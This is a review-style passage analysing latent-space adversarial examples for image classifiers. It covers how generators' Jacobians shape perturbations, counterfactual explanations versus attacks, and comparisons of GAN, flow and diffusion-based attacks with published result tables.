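With too few Gaussians, the projection left points more than three times as far from where they started as the perturbation had. Using as many Gaussians as classes reduced the error to about a quarter. Part of this improvement came from the class-aware version also starting a separate search in every class, which made it less likely to get stuck in the wrong one. When Jang and colleagues later gave both versions the same number of starts, the class-aware version's decision boundary still looked closer to the ideal, but they compared only pictures of the boundaries.

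The theorem assumes that the classes are separate, an assumption Kindermans and Staats criticise. If two classes do meet, the bridge between them may consist of ordinary ambiguous digits. Training a generator for each class, as Stutz and colleagues did, removes the bridges between classes but not those within a class that has separate parts. Sevens with and without a crossbar, for example, might form separate parts. The theorem also doesn't specify what the images on a bridge look like, so they could be noise or clean blends of two digits.

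### Distorted regions in diffusion models

Much larger generators also produce images that nobody would mistake for real data. In *Discovering Failure Modes of Text-Guided Diffusion Models via Adversarial Search*, Liu, Kortylewski and colleagues (2023) studied models that turn a written prompt and a random latent code into a picture. They kept a simple prompt fixed, such as "A photo of a cat", and searched for a small change to the code that would stop the picture from showing a cat. Several image classifiers guided the search, and people checked the results.

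Some of the latent codes that Liu and colleagues found produced badly distorted pictures. To check whether random sampling could plausibly produce these codes, they tested whether the numbers in each one looked like draws from a standard Gaussian. The codes passed checks of their mean and variance and a standard test of normality. Liu and colleagues then widened the range of each coordinate around a code until the codes no longer looked Gaussian or the pictures were no longer distorted. Each code lay in a connected region where every sample gave a similar distorted picture. The distortion persisted when they changed the prompt.

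When Liu and colleagues gave the search a target class, it found distorted pictures that people could not make sense of but that classifiers, including one designed to cope with corrupted images, confidently assigned to the target. One picture contained a white texture with black spots, which Liu and colleagues link to a Dalmatian's coat. These pictures are the most direct support for the opposing view, because they come straight from the generator and from ordinary codes, yet people cannot recognise any object in them. The distortion is neither faint nor spread thinly over the original picture, though, so "noise-like" is not quite the right description even here.

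A search found these regions, so their existence does not show how often a user would encounter one. The models date from 2021 to 2023, and later models may have fewer such regions.

Liu and colleagues also tested latent search without safeguards by comparing plain PGD on the latent code with their full method, using 20 common objects and 512 runs per experiment.

| | Failures according to the classifiers | Failures confirmed by people | Successful codes that looked abnormal |
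|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 2.1, plain PGD | 64.3% | 12.5% | 75.0% |
| Stable Diffusion 2.1, full method | 100% | 80.7% | 12.7% |
| DeepFloyd, plain PGD | 59.8% | 11.3% | 72.4% |
| DeepFloyd, full method | 100% | 74.6% | 14.1% |

People judged that the picture did match the prompt in about four out of five apparent successes of plain PGD. The search was meant to find faults in the generator, but it mostly found faults in the classifiers. It also moved towards latent codes that random sampling rarely produces. Few such codes appear during training, so there is less reason to expect the generator to produce sensible pictures from them.

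Many of the false alarms seem to have involved texture and style. Liu and colleagues added a classifier trained only on outline drawings, which responds to shape, and in a comparison of 40 runs the share of failures that people confirmed rose from 32.5% to 77.5%. They attribute the earlier mistakes to the other classifiers' reliance on texture and sensitivity to drastic changes of style, as well as to adversarial noise. People can describe a drastic change of style, so plain latent search probably returned both semantic and noise-like errors.

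### The semantic divide

If a change can be small and stay within the generator's range without being meaningful, something else has to make the difference. Browne and Swift (2020), in *Semantics and explanation*, reach this conclusion from research on explaining automated decisions. A counterfactual explanation identifies a small change to the input that would have changed the outcome. For example, a bank might tell an applicant that an income of £45,000 instead of £30,000 would have secured the loan. Formally, the task is to

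minimise d(x, x′) over x′, subject to f(x′) = y′,

where d is a distance and y′ is the desired outcome. An attacker looking for the smallest adversarial perturbation solves the same problem. Yet one solution helps the applicant understand the decision, while the other leaves everyone puzzled.

Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell, who proposed counterfactual explanations of this kind, suggested two reasons for the difference. One was that adversarial attacks use unsuitable distance measures, which favour tiny changes to many inputs over a larger change to a few. Browne and Swift answer with an attack that changes a single pixel. This change is visible, affects as few inputs as possible and, for most images, makes a network choose another class, but it doesn't explain anything.

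The other suggested reason was that adversarial images are not "possible worlds", because they fall outside the space of real images. Browne and Swift concede that such precise noise is unlikely to arise by chance, but they object that people constantly encounter manipulated images, and that some adversarial images still work after being printed and photographed.

Browne and Swift attribute the difference to what the changed quantities mean. Income means something to a loan applicant, but the redness of one pixel means almost nothing to someone asking why a network classified an image as a building. They call this distinction the "explanatory divide". Zaher, Trzaskowski and colleagues (2026) call it the semantic divide in *Counterfactual Explanations on Robust Perceptual Geodesics*.

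Browne and Swift discuss pixels and the hidden layers of classifiers, but their argument extends to latent codes. Stutz and colleagues built the FONTS generator so that the numbers in a code represent slant, size and rotation. In an ordinary GAN, nobody assigns a meaning to any coordinate, so a direction that raises a classifier's loss may not correspond to anything a person could name. Restricting the search to the generator's range ensures, at best, only that the result is a possible image.

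Some researchers still rely on that restriction. *LeapFactual* (2025), which presents a counterfactual explanation method, states that generative models keep samples within the data distribution and so avoid adversarial artefacts. Taken as a general rule, this claim conflicts with the results of Athalye and colleagues and Liu and colleagues.

Browne and Swift's criterion is harder to apply than a distance measure because it depends on what a person can recognise. It is also unclear whether Jalal and colleagues' faces meet it. Slightly wider eyes are a change in content, but a person who has to compare two pictures closely to notice the change would hardly accept it as the reason for a different answer.

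### Weak and expressive generators

Supporters of the first view can reply that all these failures come from poor generators. Samangouei and colleagues themselves warn that Defense-GAN depends on how well its GAN is trained, and Jalal and colleagues say their method's main limitation is that it needs a good generator. Jang and colleagues' projection errors fell sharply once the flow matched the number of classes. The reply also fits the results on Squiggles, where the generator was exact and latent errors were rare.

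A good generator must be able to produce every real image and nothing else. Greater capacity helps it cover the real images but can make it harder to exclude others, because a generator flexible enough to reproduce the fine detail of any photograph may also be able to reproduce a faint adversarial pattern. Normalizing flows are the extreme case, since a flow that covers the whole pixel space can produce any pixel perturbation. Such a flow may give noisy images a very low probability, but an attack that only maximises loss within a bound on the latent code does not use that probability.

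An exact generator would avoid this dilemma, but researchers have exact generators only for data they made themselves. With a learned generator, the results depend heavily on how the search measures distance. Zaher and colleagues argue that even a high-capacity generator can lead a search to on-manifold adversarial examples when the distance measure is not robust.

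## How the generator's geometry shapes a perturbation

Equal-sized changes to a generator's latent code can alter the image by very different amounts, so a latent search moves easily in some image directions and hardly at all in others. Latent perturbations can therefore be meaningful most of the time even when the generator can also produce noise-like ones. The resulting perturbation depends on the generator's derivatives and the classifier's gradient, and a calculation for one small step shows how the two combine.

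### One latent step, seen in the image

Let g be the gradient of the classifier's loss with respect to the pixels, and let η now stand for a step size. A pixel attack that follows the gradient adds ηg to the image. A latent attack needs the gradient with respect to the code instead, which by the chain rule is Jᵀg. Here J is the generator's Jacobian, the matrix of derivatives J(z) from the first section, with a row for each pixel value and a column for each number in the code. The attacker moves the code by ηJᵀg, and for small η the image changes by

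G(z + ηJᵀg) − G(z) ≈ ηJJᵀg.

Going through the generator therefore replaces g with JJᵀg. The singular value decomposition of J gives a set of perpendicular image directions, each paired with a latent direction. The singular value s of each pair is the length of the image change produced by one unit of change in the latent direction. JJᵀ multiplies the part of g along each image direction by s². This amplifies the parts along directions in which the outputs vary strongly, shrinks those along directions in which they vary weakly, and removes those that no small latent change can produce.

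This invented example has a digit generator and three image directions: stroke thickness, a faint texture that the generator can barely produce, and speckle that it cannot produce. The table shows one latent step against two classifiers, omitting the factor η.

| | Stroke thickness | Faint texture | Unreachable speckle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Singular value s | 5 | 0.1 | 0 |
| Multiplier s² | 25 | 0.01 | 0 |
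| Classifier moderately sensitive to texture: pixel gradient | 0.1 | 1 | 10 |
| The same classifier: latent step | 2.5 | 0.01 | 0 |
| Classifier extremely sensitive to texture: pixel gradient | 0.0001 | 10 | 10 |
| The same classifier: latent step | 0.0025 | 0.1 | 0 |

Against the moderately sensitive classifier, a pixel attack would add mostly speckle, while the latent step almost purely changes stroke thickness, which is a meaningful change. Against the extremely sensitive classifier, the latent step mostly adds faint texture, a noise-like change that stays inside the generator's range. In both cases, the same generator weights thickness over texture by a factor of (5/0.1)², or 2,500, so texture dominates the step only if the classifier's gradient is more than 2,500 times larger for texture than for thickness.

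The algebra alone does not determine whether a strong or weak direction is meaningful. In a well-trained generator, the strong directions are those in which real images vary a lot, and they often correspond to features we can name, such as pose or thickness. But a change in content can also be weak. In some of Kindermans and Staats's Squiggles pictures, for example, the label depends on tiny loops that alter few pixels.

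The s² rule holds for plain gradient steps. Many attacks use the sign of the gradient, or an optimiser such as Adam that rescales each coordinate, which changes the balance between strong and weak directions. These attacks still cannot move the image in the unreachable directions, because any small latent step changes the image by J times that step.

### Measuring the step in pixels

A small latent perturbation ζ changes the image by about Jζ, whose squared length is

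‖Jζ‖² = ζᵀ(JᵀJ)ζ.

The matrix JᵀJ is called the pullback metric because it carries the measure of distance in pixel space back to the latent space. It is an example of a Riemannian metric, a measure of distance that can vary from point to point.

An attacker can use the pullback metric to correct for the generator's unevenness by moving the code along (JᵀJ)⁻¹Jᵀg instead of Jᵀg. This requires that no latent direction leaves the image unchanged, since otherwise the inverse does not exist. The image then changes by

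ηJ(JᵀJ)⁻¹Jᵀg,

which is η times the plain projection of g onto the generator's tangent space, the set of image directions that small latent changes can reach. The projection removes the unreachable part of g and leaves the rest as it was. For the moderately sensitive classifier, with g = (0.1, 1, 10), the corrected step is (0.1, 1, 0). Texture now outweighs thickness by ten to one, whereas in the uncorrected step thickness outweighed texture by 250 to one. Respecting pixel geometry can thus restore a weak direction that a plain latent step would have suppressed.

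To first order, the projection is also the best choice for an attacker who stays within the generator's range and limits the pixel distance between images, while the plain step is best for one who limits the ℓ2 length of the latent perturbation. This may explain part of the disagreement between the two views. Stutz et al., who found mostly meaningful changes, limited how far the latent code could move. Athalye et al. and Jalal et al., who found errors very close to an original image or to each other, penalised or limited the distance between images.

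The same arithmetic may explain why Defense-GAN became less accurate on attacked digits when its search for the nearest generator output ran too long. Gradient descent on pixel distance reduces the error in each direction at a rate proportional to s². In the example, it would reproduce a stroke's thickness 2,500 times as fast as the faint texture, so the search would copy the texture only if it ran for long enough.

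### How classifier gradients line up with the generator

Whether real gradients resemble either example has to be measured. *Generative Model Inversion Through the Lens of the Manifold Hypothesis* (Peng, Han and colleagues, 2025) provides some of the measurements in a study of model inversion, a privacy attack. The attacker tries to reconstruct a typical training image of a class, such as one person's face, by searching a GAN's latent space for an image that the classifier assigns to that class with high confidence. The goal differs from that of an adversarial attack, but the gradient passes through the generator in the same way. The paper derives the same JJᵀ, calls it an "unnormalized projector", and describes its effect as removing noise from the gradient.

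Peng and colleagues' alignment score is the length of the gradient g after true projection onto the tangent space, divided by its original length. A score of 1 means small latent changes can reproduce the whole gradient. A random vector scores about √(k/d), where k is the number of latent dimensions and d the number of pixel values. This gives 0.090 for their smaller GAN and 0.058 for their larger one. The gradients they recorded during the attacks scored only slightly higher, and the scores stayed low even as the classifier became more confident in the target class.

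They also measured alignment on real face photographs, using the decoder of Stable Diffusion's autoencoder to estimate the tangent space. Two ordinary face classifiers scored about 0.15 and 0.18. By the same formula, a random vector would score 0.144, since the decoder has 256 latent dimensions for 12,288 pixel values. About 2% and 3% of the gradients' squared length lay in the tangent space, compared with 2.1% expected by chance. This agrees with Shamir and colleagues' finding that pixel attacks on photographs leave the manifold mainly because so few directions lie along it.

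The alignment score doesn't determine which kind of change a latent step will make, because it counts strong and weak directions equally. The gradient (0.1, 1, 10) scores 0.10, close to the measured values, but so does (1, 0.1, 10), which favours thickness. Deciding between the two views would require knowing how the small reachable part of the gradient divides between strong and weak directions.

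A classifier's alignment can be changed, however. Peng and colleagues added a term to the training loss that rewards alignment, and pictures of the gradients then showed clearer facial features. In one face classifier, raising the alignment score from 0.175 to 0.339 lowered test accuracy from 96.53% to 93.75% and raised the success rate of model inversion from 77.92% to 80.76%. At a score of 0.406, accuracy fell to 91.80% and inversion success to 69.72%. Peng and colleagues ran a single attack on each classifier, so the three-point rise is weak evidence that better alignment helps inversion. An attacker can also improve alignment without retraining the classifier, by averaging the gradient over cropped, flipped or slightly rotated copies of the image. With 50 copies, the success rate of inversion on another classifier rose from 86.08% to 91.32%.

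### The argument for plain latent steps

A normalizing flow that covers the whole pixel space can reproduce any pixel perturbation, so restricting a search to its range excludes nothing. In *Diffeomorphic Counterfactuals with Generative Models*, Dombrowski, Gerken and colleagues (2024) argue that plain gradient steps in a flow's latent space still stay close to the data manifold because of the weighting by JJᵀ. They aim to produce counterfactual explanations, and "diffeomorphic" means that the flow is a smooth map with a smooth inverse.

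Suppose that real images fill a thin layer of thickness δ around the data manifold. A flow starts from a Gaussian with the same width in every latent direction. A well-trained flow must fit nearly all of that probability into the layer, so it must strongly compress the directions that lead across it. Their first theorem makes this precise. If the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the real distribution and the flow's, a standard measure of mismatch, is below some ε smaller than 1, then more than 1 − ε of the flow's probability lies inside the layer. As δ shrinks, this is possible only if the multiplier s² for every direction across the layer goes to zero, so the effect of latent steps in those directions vanishes.

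GANs and autoencoders need stronger assumptions because their maps are not fully invertible. The second theorem of Dombrowski and colleagues assumes that the generator's range contains the whole data manifold. The proof removes the unreachable directions immediately. For each remaining direction across the layer, it follows a latent path whose images cross the layer, and treats the length of that path as fixed while the layer gets thinner. The generator then has to compress the same latent length into less and less image space. But a generator whose outputs cross the layer quickly would need only a short stretch of path and would not have to compress anything. The bridges between classes that Jang and colleagues described might behave this way.

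Both theorems also keep the classifier fixed as the multiplier goes to zero, so the limit doesn't account for a changing gradient. On real data the layer has some thickness and the multiplier is small but not zero, so a large enough gradient can compensate for it, as in the example of the extremely sensitive classifier. If training makes classifiers steep in these directions, as Shamir and colleagues propose, the gradient could grow as the multiplier shrinks.

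The experiments fit the argument where the manifold is known. Dombrowski and colleagues placed two classes on a helix in three-dimensional space, trained a flow on it, and changed the class of 1,000 points with each method. Gradient steps in the original space ended at a median distance of 2.34 from the helix, while latent steps ended at 0.01. The helix is a simpler case than images, though, because only two independent directions lead away from it, rather than thousands.

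On images, each search continued until the classifier was 99% confident in a chosen class. Latent steps closed the gap at the top of a handwritten "4" to make a "9", lightened hair in photographs of faces, and brightened the centre of chest X-rays so that the heart looked enlarged. Pixel steps added unstructured noise. Simpler, separately trained classifiers assigned the new class considerably more often after latent changes than after pixel changes. The flows' Jacobians had a few large singular values and many small ones, consistent with the theory.

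These results show that plain steps in latent space can make semantic changes, but they are weaker evidence about adversarial examples. Dombrowski and colleagues wanted a "4" to really become a "9", but an attacker would count that as a failure because the classifier's new answer is correct.

They also obtained convincing changes in hair colour with a StyleGAN, a large GAN that produced faces of 1,024 by 1,024 pixels, but they shrank these faces to 64 by 64 before classifying them. Shrinking an image removes fine texture, so the classifier could hardly respond to it and the gradient was unlikely to include it.

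### A metric built from robust features

Zaher and colleagues tested plain latent steps on StyleGAN images and got much worse results. Some faces were stretched, some animals had features of two species, and one leaf had an unnatural spike. They call these images off-manifold, but they define the data manifold as the generator's range, which contains every image it produces. Their criticism makes sense if the manifold is instead that of the real data.

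They argue that correcting the steps with the inverse pullback metric does not solve the problem, because pixel distance poorly reflects what people see. Replacing pixel distance with distance between an ordinary classifier's internal features inherits that classifier's weaknesses. They add that any method working from a single point uses only the local geometry and can get stuck at a nearby adversarial example.

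Their alternative measures distance with the features of a robust network, a ResNet-50 trained adversarially on ImageNet with an ℓ2 budget of 3.0. If Hₖ is the matrix of derivatives of the network's k-th chosen layer with respect to the pixels, and Nₖ is the number of values in that layer, the metrics on image space and latent space are

M = Σₖ (1/Nₖ) HₖᵀHₖ and JᵀMJ.

Dividing by Nₖ keeps a large layer from dominating. The latent metric is a pullback metric like JᵀJ, but it measures the length of a step by how much the step changes the robust features.

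The search, called Perceptual Counterfactual Geodesics (PCG), adjusts a whole path of latent codes. The path runs from the code of the input, say a cat, to the code of a real image from the target class, say a dog. In the first phase, 200 optimisation steps move only the points in between, minimising the sum of squared feature changes between neighbours. This pulls the path towards a geodesic, which is a path that is locally as short as possible under a given metric. In the second phase, 300 further steps also move the dog end, and the objective adds the classifier's loss for the target class, with a weight that grows over time. At regular intervals, the method finds the point on the path closest to the cat that the classifier already classifies as a dog, makes it the new end, and fills in the shortened path with new points.

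Zaher and colleagues compared PCG with plain latent steps and three other methods on photographs of cats, dogs and wild animals (AFHQ), human faces (FFHQ), and healthy and diseased leaves (PlantVillage). One of these methods, REVISE, adds a penalty on pixel distance to the plain search. The other two correct each step with a pullback metric, one based on pixels and the other on the features of the classifier under study. The table gives results for the animal photographs.

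| | Pixel ℓ2 distance from input | Robust-feature distance from input | R-FID | Semantic margin | Answer changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| REVISE | 0.73 | 2.70 | 50.1 | −0.48 | 98% |
| Plain latent steps | 1.49 | 2.90 | 46.7 | −0.14 | 92% |
| Corrected, pixel metric | 1.32 | 1.85 | 37.8 | 0.03 | 96% |
| Corrected, classifier features | 1.45 | 1.75 | 28.3 | 0.05 | 94% |
| PCG | 1.14 | 0.31 | 9.1 | 0.74 | 95% |

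R-FID and the semantic margin both compare images using a robust network's features. R-FID compares a method's images as a group with real images of the target class, and lower is better. The semantic margin is positive when an image is closer to its 16 nearest training images from the target class than to its 16 nearest from other classes. Every method nearly always changed the classifier's answer, but only PCG's images were clearly among real images of the new class. REVISE's images stayed closest to the input in pixels and had the worst margin. PCG's margin is less certain than it appears in the table, because a separate test of its default settings gave 0.42. That is still far above the other methods' margins.

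Steps corrected with the pixel metric did better than plain steps, the opposite of what the worked example would lead us to expect. One possible reason is that moving along strong directions changes an image a lot. In the example, the plain step changed stroke thickness by 2.5 and the corrected step changed it by 0.1. Repeated steps as large as the plain one could move the code into regions where the generator produces poor images. Consistent with this, the plain search made larger changes by a perceptual measure, and its failures were visible distortions rather than faint noise.

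### Whether the robust metric presupposes meaning

The robust network learned its features from ImageNet's human-supplied labels and from adversarial training, which assumes that a perturbation within the budget leaves the label unchanged, rather than from the generator's geometry. The metric therefore reflects a human judgement about which differences matter. Zaher and colleagues present their results as a challenge to Browne and Swift, who hold that a choice of distance measure cannot separate explanations from attacks. But the metric works because human labels shaped it, which partly supports Browne and Swift's point that the difference lies in what the changed features mean to people.

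Using human labels in this way is legitimate, but the test of the method should then come from another source. None of the columns in the table fully meets this standard, and no people judged the images. One column measures pixel distance, three rely on a robust network, and the last records the classifier's answer. For the semantic margin and the robust-feature distance, Zaher and colleagues used a robust Inception-V3 instead of the ResNet-50 that guides the search. This guards against a search that exploits one network's quirks, but two adversarially trained networks may share a bias. PCG also came first on the standard versions of these measures, which use ordinary networks, with an FID of 8.3 against 12.7 for the next best method, so its advantage probably doesn't come only from scoring with robust models.

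The explanation of why the metric works also has a gap. Zaher and colleagues write that the metric heavily penalizes noise-like directions. Under their formula, the penalty on a direction is the size of the change it causes in the robust features, and adversarial training teaches a network to respond little to small perturbations. To the extent that the features share this stability, the penalty on noise is small. Faint texture that fooled the ordinary classifier without changing the robust features would score well on both parts of the second-phase objective and would also have a small robust-feature distance from the input. That distance is therefore poor evidence of meaning on its own, and the semantic margin is better evidence.

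Something else probably also helps to keep the search away from such texture, most likely the real image of the target class at the far end of the path. Zaher and colleagues call this starting point critical, though the choice of image matters little. With 15 different dogs as starting points, the results for a given cat differed from one another only about a fifth as much as random dog photographs do. The other four methods all started from the input alone, so the comparison does not separate the effect of the metric from the effect of having a target image.

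They acknowledge that the metric is most trustworthy when the generator and the robust network handle similar images and the path stays where the network is robust. The first condition is probably harder to meet for diseased leaves than for cats and dogs, which are common in ImageNet. The metric also cannot repair a poor generator.

The classifier's gradient also strongly affects the result. Zaher and colleagues applied plain latent steps, with no special metric, to an animal classifier that they had fine-tuned from the robust ResNet-50. R-FID was 16.6, compared with 39.7 for plain steps on the ordinary classifier and 9.4 for PCG on an ordinary classifier. Changing the classifier thus closed about three quarters of the gap between plain steps and PCG, with the same generator and search. This does not help someone who needs to explain or attack the ordinary classifier, but it matches the worked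 example, in which the same generator gave a meaningful change for one gradient and a noise-like change for another.

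## How results differ across generators and layers

"Latent space" can mean a GAN's input vector, the activations between a generator's layers, the code of a normalizing flow, or the compressed image inside a latent diffusion model. Each space has its own Jacobian J, so its strong and weak directions also differ. A search in one space may change an object's shape, while a search in another against the same classifier mostly changes its texture.

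### Layers within one generator

An image generator works in stages, and each layer passes a set of numbers called activations to the next. An attacker can stop the generator partway, change the activations, and let the remaining layers finish the picture. If D₁ is the part of the generator before the change and D₂ the part after it, the result is

D₂(D₁(z) + p),

where p is the perturbation. Čermák and Adam (2022), in *Adversarial Examples by Perturbing High-level Features in Intermediate Decoder Layers*, point out that this formula covers both kinds of attack. If D₁ does nothing, p is a change to the latent code, and if D₂ does nothing, p is a pixel perturbation. The Jacobian that matters is that of D₂ alone. At the pixel end it is the identity matrix, so JJᵀ no longer favours one direction over another.

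Dunn, Hanu and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating Robustness to Context-Sensitive Feature Perturbations of Different Granularities*, applied this idea to BigGAN, a large GAN that generates pictures of ImageNet classes. They chose a wrong class at random and searched for a perturbation that made the classifier choose it. Some activations normally vary much more than others, so they scaled the change to each activation by its standard deviation. They also capped the perturbation's length, starting at 1 and raising the cap by 3% plus 0.1 after every step until the classifier gave the wrong answer. The final length therefore roughly measures how large a change the classifier can withstand.

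In one example, perturbing all layers changed the classifier's answer from "volcano" to "goldfish". The sky darkened, lava erupted and a rocky outcrop appeared in the foreground, while the texture of the trees, rocks and cloud changed slightly. When Dunn and colleagues perturbed only some of the layers, early layers produced larger changes, such as to an object's shape, and late layers changed texture.

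The sizes of the layers help explain this pattern. Dunn and colleagues also attacked a GAN that generates faces 512 pixels wide. Its first block outputs 8,192 activations in a 4 by 4 grid, so each cell corresponds to a patch 128 pixels wide. Its last large block works at full resolution, where one activation affects only a few pixels. That block outputs 8,388,608 activations, more than ten times the 786,432 values in the finished picture. A short latent code confines the output to a low-dimensional surface, but perturbing this many activations can move the output off it. Even at an early layer, perturbed activations are usually ones that no latent code would have produced, so the picture can fall outside the original generator's range.

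Five people judged each picture. They first rejected more than a quarter of the unperturbed pictures because BigGAN had failed to produce the intended class, then voted on whether the perturbed versions of the rest still showed that class. The table gives the average perturbation length needed to make the classifier give the wrong answer when the search could change only six of BigGAN's 18 layers. Lengths are comparable only within a column.

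| Classifier | First six layers | Middle six | Last six |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard ResNet-50 | 89 | 4.2 | 7.4 |
| EfficientNet-B4 | 97 | 22 | 24 |
| ResNet-50, adversarially trained (ℓ2) | 33 | 21 | 141 |
| ResNet-50, adversarially trained (ℓ∞) | 29 | 22 | 102 |

Adversarial training on pixel perturbations made classifiers far harder to fool through the generator's last layers, so perturbations there behave much like pixel perturbations. This supports the link between depth and content without relying on people to describe the images. The same training made classifiers easier to fool through the first layers. Dunn and colleagues suggest that a classifier trained to ignore fine texture relies more on coarse features, including unreliable ones. Part of the difference may reflect weaker classifiers, because the two adversarially trained networks had accuracies of 57.9% and 55.5% on unperturbed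 images, compared with 76.2% for the standard ResNet-50. On handwritten digits, adversarial training had no effect on robustness to changes in early layers.

Čermák and Adam used a GAN with an encoder to attack photographs of animals. They started from a picture of broccoli that the classifier labelled "broccoli" and moved its activations towards those of the animal photograph. They shortened any step that would have made the classifier label the animal correctly, so the final picture was close to the photograph but still classified as broccoli. Changes at the second intermediate layer gave one bird a longer beak and another a thicker one, and altered the texture of a dog's fur. In a comparison of layers, changes at the first layer turned a bird entirely black against a uniform background, while changes at the third were almost pixel noise.

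Some of this content came from the starting picture of broccoli. The picture of the dog kept a slight green tint, and starting from a whiter piece of broccoli led to whiter results. The starting picture had a large effect at early layers and a negligible one at the third layer. Semantic changes at early layers therefore do not necessarily show which features the classifier relies on. Čermák and Adam also selected the animals by hand, and their method can attack only images that the decoder can represent.

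The digit experiments show that the choice of classifier can matter as much as the choice of space. Against an ordinary classifier, the pixel attack changed 58% of the pixels on average and the intermediate-layer attack changed 33%. Against a classifier adversarially trained under the ℓ∞ norm, the pixel attack changed 28% and the intermediate-layer attack changed 29%.

### Normalizing flows

A normalizing flow is exactly invertible and its latent code is as large as the image, so it can generate any pixel perturbation. Any restriction on the perturbation therefore has to come from how the attacker searches the latent space.

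One option is to limit the length of the latent perturbation. To first order, a perturbation of length η can change the image by at most ηs along an image direction with singular value s. In the invented digit example, s was 5 for stroke thickness and 0.1 for faint texture, so a limit of 1 would allow a thickness change of 5 but a texture change of only 0.1. The limit keeps changes meaningful if it is small and the flow strongly compresses noise-like directions.

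In *Semantic Perturbations with Normalizing Flows for Improved Generalization*, Yüksel, Stich and colleagues (2021) limited the size of perturbations in the latent space of Glow, a normalizing flow. On CIFAR-10, the limit was an ℓ2 length of 1, and they took three gradient steps. The changes depended on the image's content, and in one case they covered a car's windows. Training classifiers with the perturbed images improved accuracy on ordinary test images.

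| | Average ℓ2 change in the image | FID against training images |
|---|---|---|
| Pixel attack, ℓ∞ budget of 0.03 | 1.13 | 23.61 |
| Random latent noise | 4.18 | 3.71 |
| Latent attack | 4.61 | 3.65 |

The latent attack changed the image about four times as much as the pixel attack, yet its results were statistically much closer to the training data, as measured by FID. Random latent noise gave an FID almost as low, so the low FID comes mainly from the flow rather than from the choice of adversarial direction. The random perturbations had a latent length of roughly 10, judging by how Yüksel and colleagues generated them, while the attack's had a length of at most 1. The attack still moved the image slightly further, which is about eleven times as far per unit of latent change. This is what we would expect if gradient steps favour the latent directions that change the image most.

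Exact inversion guarantees only that an unchanged latent code returns the original image. Yüksel and colleagues also credit it with ensuring that small latent perturbations keep the label, but the most-changed pixel value in their images typically moved by 0.44 of the brightness range, and they did not ask people whether the labels still applied. Their results agree with those of Dunn and colleagues on one point: the latent attack reduced accuracy more for a classifier trained on pixel attacks (by 57%) than for a standard classifier (by 38%).

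Other flow-based attacks limit how much the pixels can change. *AdvFlow* (Dolatabadi, Erfani and Leckie, 2020) assumes an attacker who sees only the classifier's output. The method draws codes from a Gaussian centred near the original image's code, decodes them, and projects each result to within a fixed pixel distance of the original. It then moves the centre towards the codes that most reduce the true label's lead over other labels. On photographs of faces, the perturbations followed the structure of the face, unlike those of a similar attack without a flow.

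Dolatabadi and colleagues prove that the resulting pixel changes are approximately Gaussian and dependent across pixels. Under the linear approximation, independent noise of variance σ² in the code becomes image noise with covariance σ²JJᵀ, so pixels are correlated along the directions the flow amplifies most. Noise with this structure can follow the outline of a face without changing any attribute a person could name.

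*AFLOW* (2023) optimises the latent code by gradient descent and then clips the decoded image to a pixel budget. With a GAN, clipping can push the image out of the generator's range, but with a flow the clipped image still has a latent code.

A pixel budget does little to keep a flow's adversarial perturbations structured. A flow can change an image in every pixel direction, so projecting the classifier's gradient onto the reachable directions leaves it unchanged, and the best first-order attack is the ordinary pixel attack. Latent searches on a flow stay structured only because they start at the original code, take plain latent steps, and stop before changes along weak directions build up.

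*Black-box Adversarial Example Generation with Normalizing Flows* (2020) relies on the observation that neighbouring codes tend to produce visually similar pictures. But a faint pixel perturbation also produces a similar picture, so similarity helps preserve the label without giving the change semantic content. Yüksel and colleagues suggest a stricter check that uses the flow's probability density to reject images unlikely to lie on the manifold.

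### The image code of a latent diffusion model

Stable Diffusion's autoencoder compresses a colour image of 256 by 256 pixels into an image code of 4,096 numbers, one for every 48 pixel values. The initial noise is the same size, but a change to it passes through the whole denoising process, which can rearrange the picture. Liu and colleagues found their distorted objects in this noise space. A change to the image code passes only through the decoder and bypasses the diffusion model, which learned what plausible codes look like.

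Zheng (2023), in *Latent Magic*, attacked the image code with 30 steps of gradient ascent and no limit on the size of the perturbation. In one result, the largest change to any pixel was 0.82 of the brightness range, yet the image looked almost unchanged. A pixel attack with the same ℓ∞ limit covered the picture in noise. This comparison favours the latent attack, because the ℓ∞ norm measures only the largest change and the pixel attack could make large changes everywhere.

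Zheng therefore proposes a score that weighs an attack's strength against the loss of similarity. Apart from small constants, and with the sign chosen to make it positive, the score is

−log(1 − a) / s,

where a is the relative fall in the classifier's accuracy. The quantity s is the relative fall in SSIM, a measure of how well two images match in local brightness, contrast and structure, which equals 1 for identical images. Against ConvNeXt, a convolutional network, the latent attack scored 153.8 and a pixel attack 22.5.

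Zheng concedes that this comparison is unfair. The score measures loss of similarity relative to the autoencoder's unperturbed reconstruction for latent attacks, but relative to the original photograph for pixel attacks. The published scores and accuracies imply that the pixel attack's SSIM was about 0.81 and that the latent attack lost only about 2% relative to the reconstruction. Shaar and colleagues measured an SSIM of 0.84 for reconstructions from an earlier version of the autoencoder. If Zheng's reconstructions were about as good, the two attacks produced images about equally similar to the original photographs.

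For images made against ConvNeXt, the latent attack transferred better than the pixel attack, meaning that its images more often fooled classifiers the attacker had not used. It reduced the average accuracy of three other networks from 81% to 40%, while the pixel attack reduced it to 53%. But for images made against a vision transformer, a type of network that relates patches of an image to one another, a single-step pixel attack transferred better. The pixel attacks were also limited to changes of 10 brightness levels out of 255, while the latent attack had no such limit.

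Shaar and colleagues designed their Latent Transfer Attack to produce images that transfer to other models. At each step they average the loss over randomly resized and cropped versions of the decoded image, and every ten steps they slightly blur the latent perturbation. The table gives results for images made against a ResNet-50. DiffAttack also perturbs the image's latent code but runs several denoising steps before decoding.

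| Attack | Success on four other convolutional networks | Success on four vision transformers | Peak signal-to-noise ratio | Images people judged original |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P2FA (pixel) | 94.5% | 68.1% | 26.9 dB | 11.5% |
| BFA (pixel) | 91.6% | 72.8% | 26.9 dB | not tested |
| DiffAttack | 50.0% | 41.9% | 23.3 dB | 57.0% |
| Latent Transfer Attack | 90.9% | 86.5% | 22.3 dB | 19.0% |

The latent attack's advantage comes entirely from its results on transformers. It also changed the images more. Its signal-to-noise ratio was 4.7 decibels lower than P2FA's, which means nearly three times the squared pixel error, although the autoencoder's own reconstruction error accounts for some of this. The nominal pixel budget had almost no effect on success, which stayed between about 89.5% and 89.9% as Shaar and colleagues varied the budget from 4/255 to 32/255. Their most successful attack, against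 an older network called VGG-16, also had the lowest signal-to-noise ratio, at 18.8 decibels. The experiments therefore do not show how much of the benefit comes from using the latent space and how much comes from making larger changes.

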